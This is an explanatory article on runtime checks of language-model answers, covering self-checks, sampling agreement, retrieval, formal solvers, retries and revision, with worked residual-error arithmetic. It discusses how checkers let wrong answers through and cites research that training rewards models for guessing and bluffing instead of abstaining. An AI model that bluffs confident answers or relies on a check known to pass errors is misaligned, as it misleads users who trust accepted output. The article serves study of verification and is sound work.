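# Runtime self-checking of language model outputs: what it guarantees and how much error remains

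## What runtime checks are and what they can promise

A runtime check is a test that a deployed system runs on an individual answer from a language model before releasing it. The generator produces the answer, and the checker, which many papers call a verifier, accepts or rejects it. Companies use these checks in customer-service chatbots, research assistants and tools that answer questions about insurance or refund rules, where a confident mistake can cost money. The checks differ widely in what they examine, and most let some wrong answers through.

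### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The same process produces both the trace and the answer. A trace is faithful only if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Next-token generation does not ensure this, though readers tend to assume it.

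*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces many errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the text, so the model learns them well. A private person's birthday may occur once in the training text or never, and it can't be inferred from any pattern, but the model can still learn the form of a sentence that states a birthday. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, the error rate after this stage is at least roughly the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, we should expect the model to give wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthdays.

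Later training removes many of these errors, but the incentive to guess remains because most of the tests that developers optimise for give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it didn't answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first despite its much higher error rate. Abstention means declining to answer or withholding an answer that failed its check.

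The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is a guess. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key reference missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but a reader who believed only the unhedged ones would still have been misled 40.2% of the time.

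### One question, five kinds of check

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a checking service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells and illustrates it with a park's admission policy. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can use credits to cover up to half of the final admission. Credits are sold in blocks of five at $0.60 each, and each counts for $1, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off. Visitors pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

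The obvious calculation gives the same answer as the chatbot, which is no. The low-season price is $37.50, the discount brings it to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and tax raises it to $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. But the senior can buy 15 credits for $9. The smaller discount then applies, making the admission $38.125, and the credits reduce the cash due to $23.125. Including the $9 for credits, the total is $32.125 before tax and $35.34 after, which is six cents under the limit, so the right answer is yes.

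Suppose the generator wrote the obvious calculation in its trace. The check that takes the least compute is rereading within the trace, where the model reviews its own steps and revises or keeps them before it commits to an answer. It can use only the question, its own text and what it learned in training. Here it would find four correct sums, because the mistake lies in an option that the trace never considers. This kind of failure is common. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined traces for mathematical problems and found that 67.1% of failures contained no false equation.

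Rereading repairs some errors. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the steps of 1,260 traces. Reasoning models checked a recent step an average of 19.1 times per trace and the whole answer 6.1 times. The checks on recent steps often replaced a wrong step with a right one. Earlier research had found that checks on the whole answer mostly restate it, whether or not it is right. *First Try Matters* (2025) calls reflections "confirmatory" when they leave the answer unchanged, and found that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

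A system can instead make a fresh call, sending the question and the finished answer to a model and requesting a verdict. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, the documentation for a widely available toolkit, describes a simple version. The toolkit inserts the answer into a prompt and asks a model whether the text is "illegal, unethical, or harmful to any person". A "yes" blocks the answer, as does an empty reply under the standard settings. A question about correctness can replace the one about harm. An and colleagues tried this on the park answer with two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both accepted the wrong "no" and gave plausible reasons for it.

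In a self-check, the model that wrote the answer also checks it, without outside information. Rereading within the trace is always a self-check, but a fresh call is one only if it goes to the same model and adds no new information. In Critique, a review step in Microsoft's Researcher agent, a GPT model drafts a report and Claude revises it before delivery. Critique revises text, whereas NVIDIA's template blocks it, and Critique is not a self-check because a different model reviews the draft.

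Because a model picks tokens with some randomness, it can give different answers when asked the same question several times. A system can use the agreement among these answers as evidence of correctness. In the best-known version, self-consistency, the system generates several reasoning traces and keeps the majority answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rationale that a complex problem usually has several reasoning paths that lead to the correct answer. A stricter version abstains when the samples disagree. Both versions use no information from outside the model, so their reliability depends on whether the model's errors differ from sample to sample.

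Wrong answers sometimes differ from one sample to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, which an agreement check would have caught. They also asked it to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. The word has one D, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so any two answers that matched were both wrong. The park question looks more like the letter count. If most samples follow the obvious calculation, they will agree on "no".

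Comparing an output with sources or tool results brings in evidence that the generator did not supply. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) lists retrieval, search, the results of running code, humans and other models as external signals. It warns that an improvement made with their help does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. For the park question, a calculator would confirm every sum in the trace and so support the wrong answer. A checker with the full policy, which includes the rule about credits, could reject that answer if it worked out that credits save money here. A checker that retrieved only the lines on fees and discounts would lack the evidence to reject it. Systems usually run such comparisons claim by claim, then withhold the answer, delete the unsupported claims or rewrite them.

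The last kind is a proof tested by a program. The generator may write the proof in a formal language, or a program may search for one. Either way, a person or program must first translate the question and the claim from ordinary language into a language that a program can check, which is called formalisation. In the AWS service, language models turn the policy into logical rules, and then turn the exchange into premises (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (no entry). A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, tests whether the conclusion follows. In the park example, it found a case with 15 credits in which the visitor gets in. The service therefore did not mark the answer as valid, and it returned the counterexample, which a generator can use to write a better answer. The application that uses the service decides whether to release an answer,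 rewrite it or ask the user for clarification.

On this question, the solver caught an error that two capable models had missed. But a solver's guarantee covers only the formula it received, not the sentence a person wrote, as Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims an extension using a fake doctor's note. The claim may come out as valid if the formal policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

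### The four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the checker accepts it or rejects it. A real check supplies numbers for the four combinations. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran a simple agreement check on the SimpleQA questions. The model answered each question twice, and the same model then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If so, the system released the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. For OpenAI's GPT-5, their published scores imply roughly these counts per 100 questions:

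| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 42 (right answer released) | 7 (right answer lost) |
| Answer is wrong | 14 (wrong answer released) | 30 (wrong answer caught) |

For the remaining 7 questions, GPT-5 gave no answer to check. Of the 93 answers it gave, 44 were wrong. The base error rate is the share of answers that are wrong before any check, here 44 of 93, or 47%. The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, here 42 of 49, or 86%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, here 14 of 44, or 32%. Residual error is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, here 14 of 56, or 25%.

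The false acceptance rate and residual error are easy to confuse because both count the same 14 answers, but they divide by different totals. The false acceptance rate is the share of all wrong answers that the checker accepts, while residual error is the share of accepted answers, the ones the user receives, that are wrong. Many papers report precision, which is one minus residual error. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that precision is also the expected accuracy of a system that keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one, with no limit on attempts.

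The same experiment on Google's Gemini 3 Pro shows why the distinction matters. The check accepted about 86% of Gemini's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones, nearly the same rates as for GPT-5. But residual error was about 13%, half of GPT-5's, because Gemini's base error rate was 28%, so fewer wrong answers reached the checker. Residual error therefore depends on the generator and the questions as well as on the checker, and a short formula gives the exact relationship.

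### Three kinds of promise

Under the strongest guarantee, every answer the checker accepts, whatever the question, is either correct or has at most a stated, very small probability of being wrong. A checker that meets this guarantee is called sound. Formal proof checkers are the standard example, and their guarantee applies to the formal statement.

A weaker promise holds on average over a stated population of questions, for example that at most 5% of the accepted answers to questions from a company's refund desk will be wrong. Any particular accepted answer may still be wrong. Engineers usually obtain such a promise by setting the checker's threshold on a calibration set, which consists of questions with known right answers. The usual assumption is that the calibration questions and the live ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities.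 Kekatos and colleagues name distribution shift as the characteristic failure. If the refund desk starts to receive questions about a new fare class, the assumption fails and the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

A past measurement does not guarantee anything about new questions. The 25% residual error for GPT-5 was measured with one check on 4,326 questions in February 2026. It may be excellent evidence about future results, but applying it to other questions requires a separate argument that they resemble the ones tested.

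A checker's accuracy is ordinarily the share of all its verdicts that are correct, whether it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. A claim of 95% accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that each accepted output is right, or even that 95% of accepted outputs will be right on average. For example, a checker that accepts everything scores 95% on a test of 1,000 answers if 950 of them are right, even though it lets through all 50 wrong ones. On harder questions, where 400 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the same checker would leave a residual error of 40%. The claim is too incomplete to use even as a past measurement, because it omits the test questions, the base error rate, and how many of the mistakes were wrong answers accepted rather than right answers rejected.

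Real claims have the same gaps. In the product announcement *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), AWS says the service that handled the park question offers provable assurance and "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses", but names no test set. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, evaluated the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each three times, with formal policies that no human had reviewed. Across all runs, the service accepted 169 of the 1,131 valid answers and 10 of the 558 that were not valid.

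By the ordinary definition that is an accuracy of 42.4%. An and colleagues' headline figure is a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning the share of all verdicts that are not wrong acceptances. A service can score well on this measured rate without being a sound checker in the strict sense. A checker that rejected everything would reach 100%, so they also report the true acceptance rate, 14.9%. They defend the measure by arguing that an operator with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. But the relevant figure for a customer who has just received an approved answer is the residual error, 5.6% (10 of 179 acceptances were wrong).

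## How much error is left after a check

Three numbers determine residual error. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the check, so that the base error rate is 1 − p. Let t be the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. Of all the answers that reach the checker, it accepts a share pt that are right and a share (1 − p)f that are wrong. Residual error is the wrong share divided by the total:

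residual error = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it receives 1,000 answers to easy questions, of which 800 are right, it accepts 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The residual error is 40 in 800, or 5%. If it receives 1,000 answers to hard questions, of which only 200 are right, the same acceptance rates let through 190 right answers and 160 wrong ones. The residual error is then 160 in 350, or about 46%.

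The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that an accepted answer is wrong are the odds before the check, (1 − p)/p, multiplied by f/t. In the example f/t is about 0.21, so the check cuts the odds from 0.25 to 0.053 on the easy questions and from 4 to 0.84 on the hard ones. The checker's effect on residual error depends only on this ratio, so a low false acceptance rate is not enough to reduce the error. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) screened nine scoring models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At a strict threshold, one model accepted only 2.7% of the wrong answers, but also only 2.7% of the right ones. Its ratio was 1, so the check would reject most answers and leave the error rate among the accepted ones unchanged.

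An operator can also use the formula to work out how good a checker must be to meet a target. For 1% residual error with t at 0.95, f must be at most about 3.8% on the easy questions and about 0.24% on the hard ones. Raising t helps much less than lowering f. On the hard questions, a checker that accepted every right answer would still leave 44% residual error, while halving f to 10% would leave 30%.

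The formula is exact when p, t and f all come from the same set of answers. If t and f come from one test and p from another, the result is only a forecast, because t and f also depend on the questions and the generator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models used as checkers accept right answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. How often they caught wrong answers did not vary predictably with difficulty, but errors from stronger generators were harder to catch. A checker tested on easy questions may therefore do worse on hard ones than the formula predicts, because t falls along with p.

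### Aletheia on four sets of problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a system for mathematical research, has produced very different levels of residual error on different problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a checker examines it, and a reviser repairs it. The cycle repeats until the checker approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit, in which case it can return no solution. Each part makes its own calls to a Gemini model, so the generator and checker may share some errors. The system doesn't use formal proof, so the checker's approval doesn't guarantee that a solution is correct.

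The developers based the design on their observation that, when they separated the model's final output from its reasoning trace and added suitable prompts, the model recognised flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest this may be because training rewards guessing and bluffing, or because a long trace makes a wrong solution look more probable.

| Problems | Gemini base model | Solutions returned | Quality of returned solutions |
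|---|---|---|---|
| 30 olympiad-style problems | January 2026 | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| PhD-level exercises | January 2026 | under 60% | over 82% |
| 10 research lemmas, two runs | January 2026 in one run, February 2026 in the other | 6 of 10 in each run | 4 of 6 right in one run, 5 of 6 in the other |
| 700 Erdős problems listed as open | November 2025 | 212 of 700 | 63 of 200 technically correct, 13 of 200 on the intended question |

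The 96% in the first row is probably an average score, not the share of proofs that were correct. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced these problems, human experts score each proof from 0 to 7. Aletheia scored 93% overall, and 93% × 30/29 is 96%, which matches an average over the 29 solutions it returned. If so, the missing 4% could come from one badly wrong proof or several with small gaps, so it doesn't mean that 4% of the returned proofs were wrong.

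On the PhD-level exercises from an internal DeepMind test, Aletheia abstained on more than 40% and was wrong on up to 18% of those it answered. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer answers in return for greater reliability, because experts have little time to check proofs. On the olympiad-style problems, Aletheia also outscored Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system without the three-part cycle, at every amount of compute tested with the same base model, which is decent evidence that the cycle helps.

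The research lemmas come from FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems. Feng and colleagues' headline result counts only the better solution to each problem, as experts judged them afterwards, and by that count all six were right. A user who runs the system once has no second solution to choose from. One of the six is also disputed, with only five of the seven experts who assessed it calling it correct. Across both runs, 3 of the 12 returned solutions were wrong, a residual error of 25%.

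The Erdős problems gave by far the worst result. Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open. The checker passed 212 responses. Mathematicians found 12 of them too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed, a residual error of 68.5%. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős intended. The other 50 solved a different reading of the problem, often a trivial one, and some of the problem statements were themselves faulty. If those 50 count as errors, the residual error was 93.5%.

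The false acceptance rate in this run is unknown, because the mathematicians graded only the responses that passed. We can calculate a lower bound by treating the whole cycle as one check on one final answer per problem. The checker passed 137 flawed answers and stopped at most 488 others, so the rate is at least 137/625, or about 22%. It is higher if some of the 488 were right or if the generator produced no finished answer to some problems. The rate per attempt may be lower, because the cycle can reject several wrong attempts at a problem before it passes one.

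A low p is enough to explain a residual error of 68.5%, even if the checker isn't especially bad. Suppose the 63 technically correct answers were nearly all the right answers the generator wrote, which would make p about 0.09. The checker from the worked example, with t = 0.95 and f = 0.20, would then accept 27% of answers and leave 68% residual error. Aletheia's checker accepted 30% and left 68.5%. Nobody measured p, so the match is only weak evidence for this explanation.

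The rows differ in more than difficulty. Feng and colleagues describe the November 2025 base model as substantially weaker than the January 2026 one, which affects both the generator and the checker. Some verdicts from the first round of Erdős grading may also be wrong, because the mathematicians worked quickly to narrow the pool and most weren't specialists in the relevant areas.

The check was still useful on the Erdős problems. It cut the experts' reading from 700 problems to 212 responses. If no rejected answer was right, it also raised the share of technically correct answers from 9% to about 31%. That share was enough for a team that planned to read every accepted answer, but it would be far too low for a service that released them unread.

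Newer systems solve more research problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent that took part in a second FirstProof batch. Referees judged six of its submissions correct up to minor revisions and rejected two, again a residual error of 25%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in a third batch, in October 2026, ProofCouncil passed nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven. It warns against pooling the batches because the problems and the scoring changed. The third-batch scores are shares of all problems, so calculating residual error would also require knowing how many of the failures were wrong submissions rather than abstentions.

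### Retrying on a single question

When a checker rejects an answer, the system can abstain or generate another one. Many systems retry until an answer passes. Aletheia does a version of this, although its reviser builds on the previous attempt. The arithmetic is simplest when each attempt starts from scratch and has the same p, t and f.

Let s be the chance that one attempt passes, so that s = pt + (1 − p)f. The chance that at least one of N attempts passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. But an answer that passes on the tenth attempt went through the same process as one that passes on the first, so it is just as likely to be wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, puts the two facts into one formula for the chance of releasing a right answer:

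(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is precision, which is one minus residual error and doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one of the N answers passes. The formula also covers a system that generates all N answers at once and picks at random among those that pass, since this is the same as shuffling the answers and taking the first one that passes.

For a hard question with p = 0.2 and the same checker as before, the system releases a right answer 19% of the time and a wrong one 16% of the time with one attempt. With ten attempts, these figures rise to 54% and 45%. The system now almost always answers, but 46% of its answers are wrong, the same share as with one attempt.

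Retries make up for right answers that the checker rejects. In Iyengar's software repair example, an agent wrote patches for 492 reported problems in public code and a language model checked them. With a single attempt, the check lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. This loss shrinks with many attempts. In a simulation by Bae, an average of 16 attempts per problem solved 5.6% of a set of very hard programming problems when the checker made no errors, and 5.1% when it rejected a fifth of the right answers. Retries can't make up for wrong answers that the checker accepts, because accepting an answer ends the search.

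### Retrying over a mix of questions

When questions vary in difficulty, as they do in real systems, retries raise residual error. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with p = 0.8, and half are very hard, with p = 0.01. The checker has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on both. An accepted answer is wrong 2.7% of the time on an easy question and 91.7% of the time on a hard one, however many attempts the system makes. But retries change the mix of accepted answers. On the first attempt, 74% of the easy questions get an accepted answer but only 10.8% of the hard ones do, so most accepted answers are to easy questions. Later attempts go mainly to the hard questions, where most accepted answers are wrong.

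| Attempts allowed per question | Right answers released per 100 questions | Wrong answers released per 100 questions | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 6 | 14% |
| 2 | 46 | 11 | 19% |
| 5 | 50 | 21 | 30% |
| 10 | 51 | 33 | 39% |
| Unlimited | 53 | 47 | 47% |

The second attempt adds about ten right answers and five wrong ones. Going from five attempts to ten adds about one right answer and eleven wrong ones. With unlimited retries, every question gets an answer, and the residual error is 47.2%, the simple average of 2.7% and 91.7%.

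The rule from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that accuracy under unlimited retries equals precision therefore holds only for a single question or for questions of equal difficulty. In the mixed set here, precision measured on single attempts would be 86%, but accuracy after unlimited retries would be 53%. The paper tested its rule on 144 pairs of generator and checker, with up to ten attempts. The gain predicted from precision correlated with the measured gain, more strongly at ten attempts than at three. This correlation shows only that the rule ranks pairs well, so the rule could still overstate the accuracy of every pair.

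The argument about retries comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests from two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker. They then ran the accepted programs through much larger test suites to see which were correct. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

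Weaker models had higher residual error in the tests. If a strong model's first answers are correct more often than a weak model's accepted answers, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate. Several of the models tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

Residual error also rose with the number of attempts, for the reason in the worked example. Tasks fell mostly into two groups, easy and hard. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this using values from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves 87% of its attempts at easy tasks and 13% at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. A rejection therefore raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. With these values, the formula gives a residual error of 16% after one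 attempt and 28% with unlimited retries.

The best limit on attempts depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a value of 1, each wrong one a penalty of between 0 and 8, and each abstention a score of 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the study treated computing as free. In the mixed example in the table, the best limit is two attempts if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the value of a right one, and one attempt if the penalty is four times that value. Above about six times, the system does better by not answering at all.

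Residual error climbed steeply with retries for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. Their experiments covered only programming tasks with tests written by people, so the numbers don't apply to other tasks or checkers, although the arithmetic applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

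Even a very accurate check can leave a high residual error (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) when almost every attempt is wrong. Bae replayed stored attempts by Llama 3 8B at programming-contest problems, where about 2% of attempts were right, and simulated a checker that accepted every right program and a small share of wrong ones. The system made an average of 16 attempts per problem and stopped once an answer passed. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, it solved 5.8% of the problems and accepted a wrong answer to 16.6%, so 74% of accepted answers were wrong. With a rate of 5%, it solved 5.1% and accepted a wrong answer to 78.5%, so 94% were wrong. With a single attempt per problem, the residual error would have been about 32% at the lower rate and 70% at the higher one. Retries are only safe here if the false acceptance rate is far below the share of attempts that are right.

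### When the generator changes

In October 2026 Iyengar repeated the comparison of weak and strong models on the same programming data and on contest problems. The two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities, so their results can appear to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues reported residual error, the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and found it higher for weak models. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which was higher for strong models. On HumanEval, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking the 17 models by f gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

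Both findings fit the formula. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every right program. With Iyengar's values of f, residual error is 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one. The strong model's mistakes are more plausible and pass more often, but it makes far fewer of them. An upgrade therefore usually lowers residual error, though by less than the drop in base error rate suggests. If f had stayed at the weak model's 1.5%, the strong model's residual error would have been about 0.2%.

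Iyengar also found that this effect depends on the kind of checker. Unit tests either pass or fail, but reward models, which are trained to rate answers, give a score that the operator compares with a threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. At a fixed threshold, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared, and the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19. The reward models had given the larger model higher scores for both right and wrong answers. An operator who changes the generator should therefore measure t and f again and, if the checker gives scores, reset the threshold.

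### Asking the checker again

A system can also use its extra computing on the check, by asking for several verdicts on the same answer and taking the majority. This makes accepted answers more reliable only if it lowers the ratio f/t. If a majority vote raises f by a larger factor than t, accepted answers become less reliable, even though the checker accepts more of the right answers.

Iyengar tested this with verdicts from eight language models. On MATH-500, a single verdict from a randomly chosen model accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority of nine such verdicts accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. The ratio f/t rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models, and a majority vote is more likely than a single verdict to accept such an answer. With nine verdicts, the share of problems solved changed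 by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points.

The same procedure worked on GPQA, where using nine verdicts instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, the share of questions that ended in a right answer rose by 4.8 percentage points. Iyengar's forecast of this gain was about double the actual figure when it used one average t and f for all questions, because the models accepted answers to easy questions more readily, whether right or wrong. With rates measured for each question, the forecast was within 0.2 percentage points.

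## What a model gains by checking its own answer

On MATH-500, taking nine verdicts instead of one helped little because the models tended to accept the same wrong answers. In a self-check, the model that made the mistake also checks it, so the errors could overlap even more. There is also a short argument that a self-check can't add any information about the world.

### The information argument

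Take a question about a fact, such as a private person's birthday.

1. The model computes its answer from the question, its parameters (the numbers that training has set) and some random draws.
2. The random draws have nothing to do with the birthday.
3. So the answer holds no information about the birthday beyond what the question and the parameters already hold.
4. A self-check computes its verdict from the question, the answer, the same parameters and new random draws.
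5. So the verdict holds no further information about the birthday either.

Let W be the fact, Q the question, θ the parameters, A the answer and V the verdict. The conditional mutual information I(W; A, V | Q, θ) is 0, which means that someone who already had Q and θ would learn nothing more about W from A and V. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else.

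The argument is valid, and its premises hold for any check that brings in no outside information. If the parameters contain no information about the birthday, rereading the answer won't recover it. But the argument proves only that a self-check can't do better than the best possible use of the question and the parameters, and the first answer may fall well short of that.

A self-check can also reduce residual error without supplying the missing fact, because the model's parameters may hold evidence that the fact is missing. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday. A system that detected the inconsistency could abstain.

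The argument is weak for questions in mathematics and logic, where the answer follows from the question. The model needs no more information about the world to answer them, but it may need more computation, which a check provides.

### Unused ability and easy checks

There is good evidence that models don't use everything they could on a first pass. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In other runs, they also repeated the wrong claim verbatim and labeled the copy as a user message, a tool output or a note from the system's memory. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but it flagged 87% of them when a copy appeared as a memory note. The most effective label raised the flagging rate by 23 to 93 percentage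 points in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, with no clear change in the other two.

So the models could recognise these errors but mostly didn't flag them. Part of the gain came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, whatever its label. Relabelling mainly made errors visible rather than improving final answers, since the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. A model may also find a planted error easier to recognise than one it would make itself.

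A self-check can also help because some answers are easier to check than to find. Solving x³ − 6x² − 5x − 14 = 0 takes some searching, but checking the answer x = 7 takes one line: 343 − 294 − 35 − 14 = 0. A model could well do this substitution correctly even after making a mistake in solving the equation.

This advantage depends on the answer as well as the question. Substitution confirms that 7 is a root, but not that it is the only real one. In the park example, a "yes" is easy to check if it comes with a plan, because the checker only has to add the cost of 15 credits to the reduced admission. But the chatbot said "no", and the checker can confirm that only by ruling out every plan the visitor could try, which is as hard as answering the original question.

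### An impossibility theorem

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that sounds much more pessimistic. In its setting, a world is a set of true statements, and a detector is given a list of possible worlds but not told which is the actual one. The detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, and can check whether the language model could output any given statement. After each step, it outputs an answer to whether the model's possible outputs include any falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its answers are right.

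By the theorem, a detector can succeed on a list of worlds exactly when a learner could eventually identify the actual world from true statements alone. Classical results by Gold and Angluin imply that no learner can do this for most lists.

For example, suppose the true statements are either the numbers from 1 up to some unknown limit or all the numbers, and the model can output any number. The detector reads the true statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. If there is no limit, it must eventually settle on "no falsehoods", say after reading 50. But the limit might be 50, with the stream only repeating old numbers from then on, so the detector must eventually switch to "falsehoods". If 51 then appears, the same reasoning applies again. Some stream will therefore make the detector change its answer forever.

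The paper wrongly says that no detector exists for its example worlds, each made up of the multiples of a given number. A detector does exist, because the smallest number in the stream eventually identifies the world. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

If the detector also reads false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible for every list of worlds. The detector can guess that the model outputs no falsehoods until it reads a labelled falsehood that the model could output, and then permanently change its guess.

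The theorem has little bearing on runtime checks. It concerns whether any of a model's possible outputs is false, so a model with one false output in a billion counts as hallucinating, while a runtime check judges one answer to one question. The theorem also does not account for prompts, and it requires eventual certainty rather than a low error rate. The agreement check on GPT-5 falls far short of that standard, but it cut the error from 47% to 25%.

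Karbasi and colleagues argue that the negative result should carry over to practice because their setting simplifies the real task. That is reasonable for some simplifications, such as unlimited computing power, but they also require the detector to succeed in every world on the list, which is harder than anything a real checker has to do. The more useful lesson is that labelled mistakes help a detector, and developers can supply those in training.

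### Revising the answer

Instead of asking for a verdict, a system can ask the model to reconsider and then release the revised answer. Each round can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let a be the accuracy before a round, r the share of wrong answers that the round repairs, and h the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that accuracy tends to r/(r + h), whatever the starting accuracy, if r and h stay constant. Here r is the share of wrong answers that become right in each round, and h is the share of right answers that become wrong. If r is 10% and h is 5%, accuracy approaches 0.10/0.15, or about 67%.

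| Rounds of revision | Accuracy, starting at 80% | Accuracy, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 78% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 47% |
| 5 | 73% | 55% |
| 10 | 69% | 61% |
| No limit | 67% | 67% |

Revision makes the better model less accurate. It repairs wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoils right ones, but it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. If the system releases every revised answer, its residual error rises from 20% towards 33%. Revision helps only if r/h, the ratio of the repair rate to the harm rate, exceeds a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before revision. At 80% accuracy r/h must be more than 4, and at 95% more than 19.

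Yang and colleagues measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions fitted well for eight models, the strongest being GPT-4 Turbo, on eight sets of questions. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. When they gave the models a perfect checker that protected every right answer, h was zero and accuracy climbed towards 100%.

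In these tests the model saw only its latest answer in each round, which makes constant rates plausible for any one question. Constant rates are less plausible for a whole set of questions, because the model corrects its answers to the easier ones early and the remaining errors are harder to fix. A system that shows the model all its previous attempts may behave differently.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates across 29 open-weight models. One round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations).

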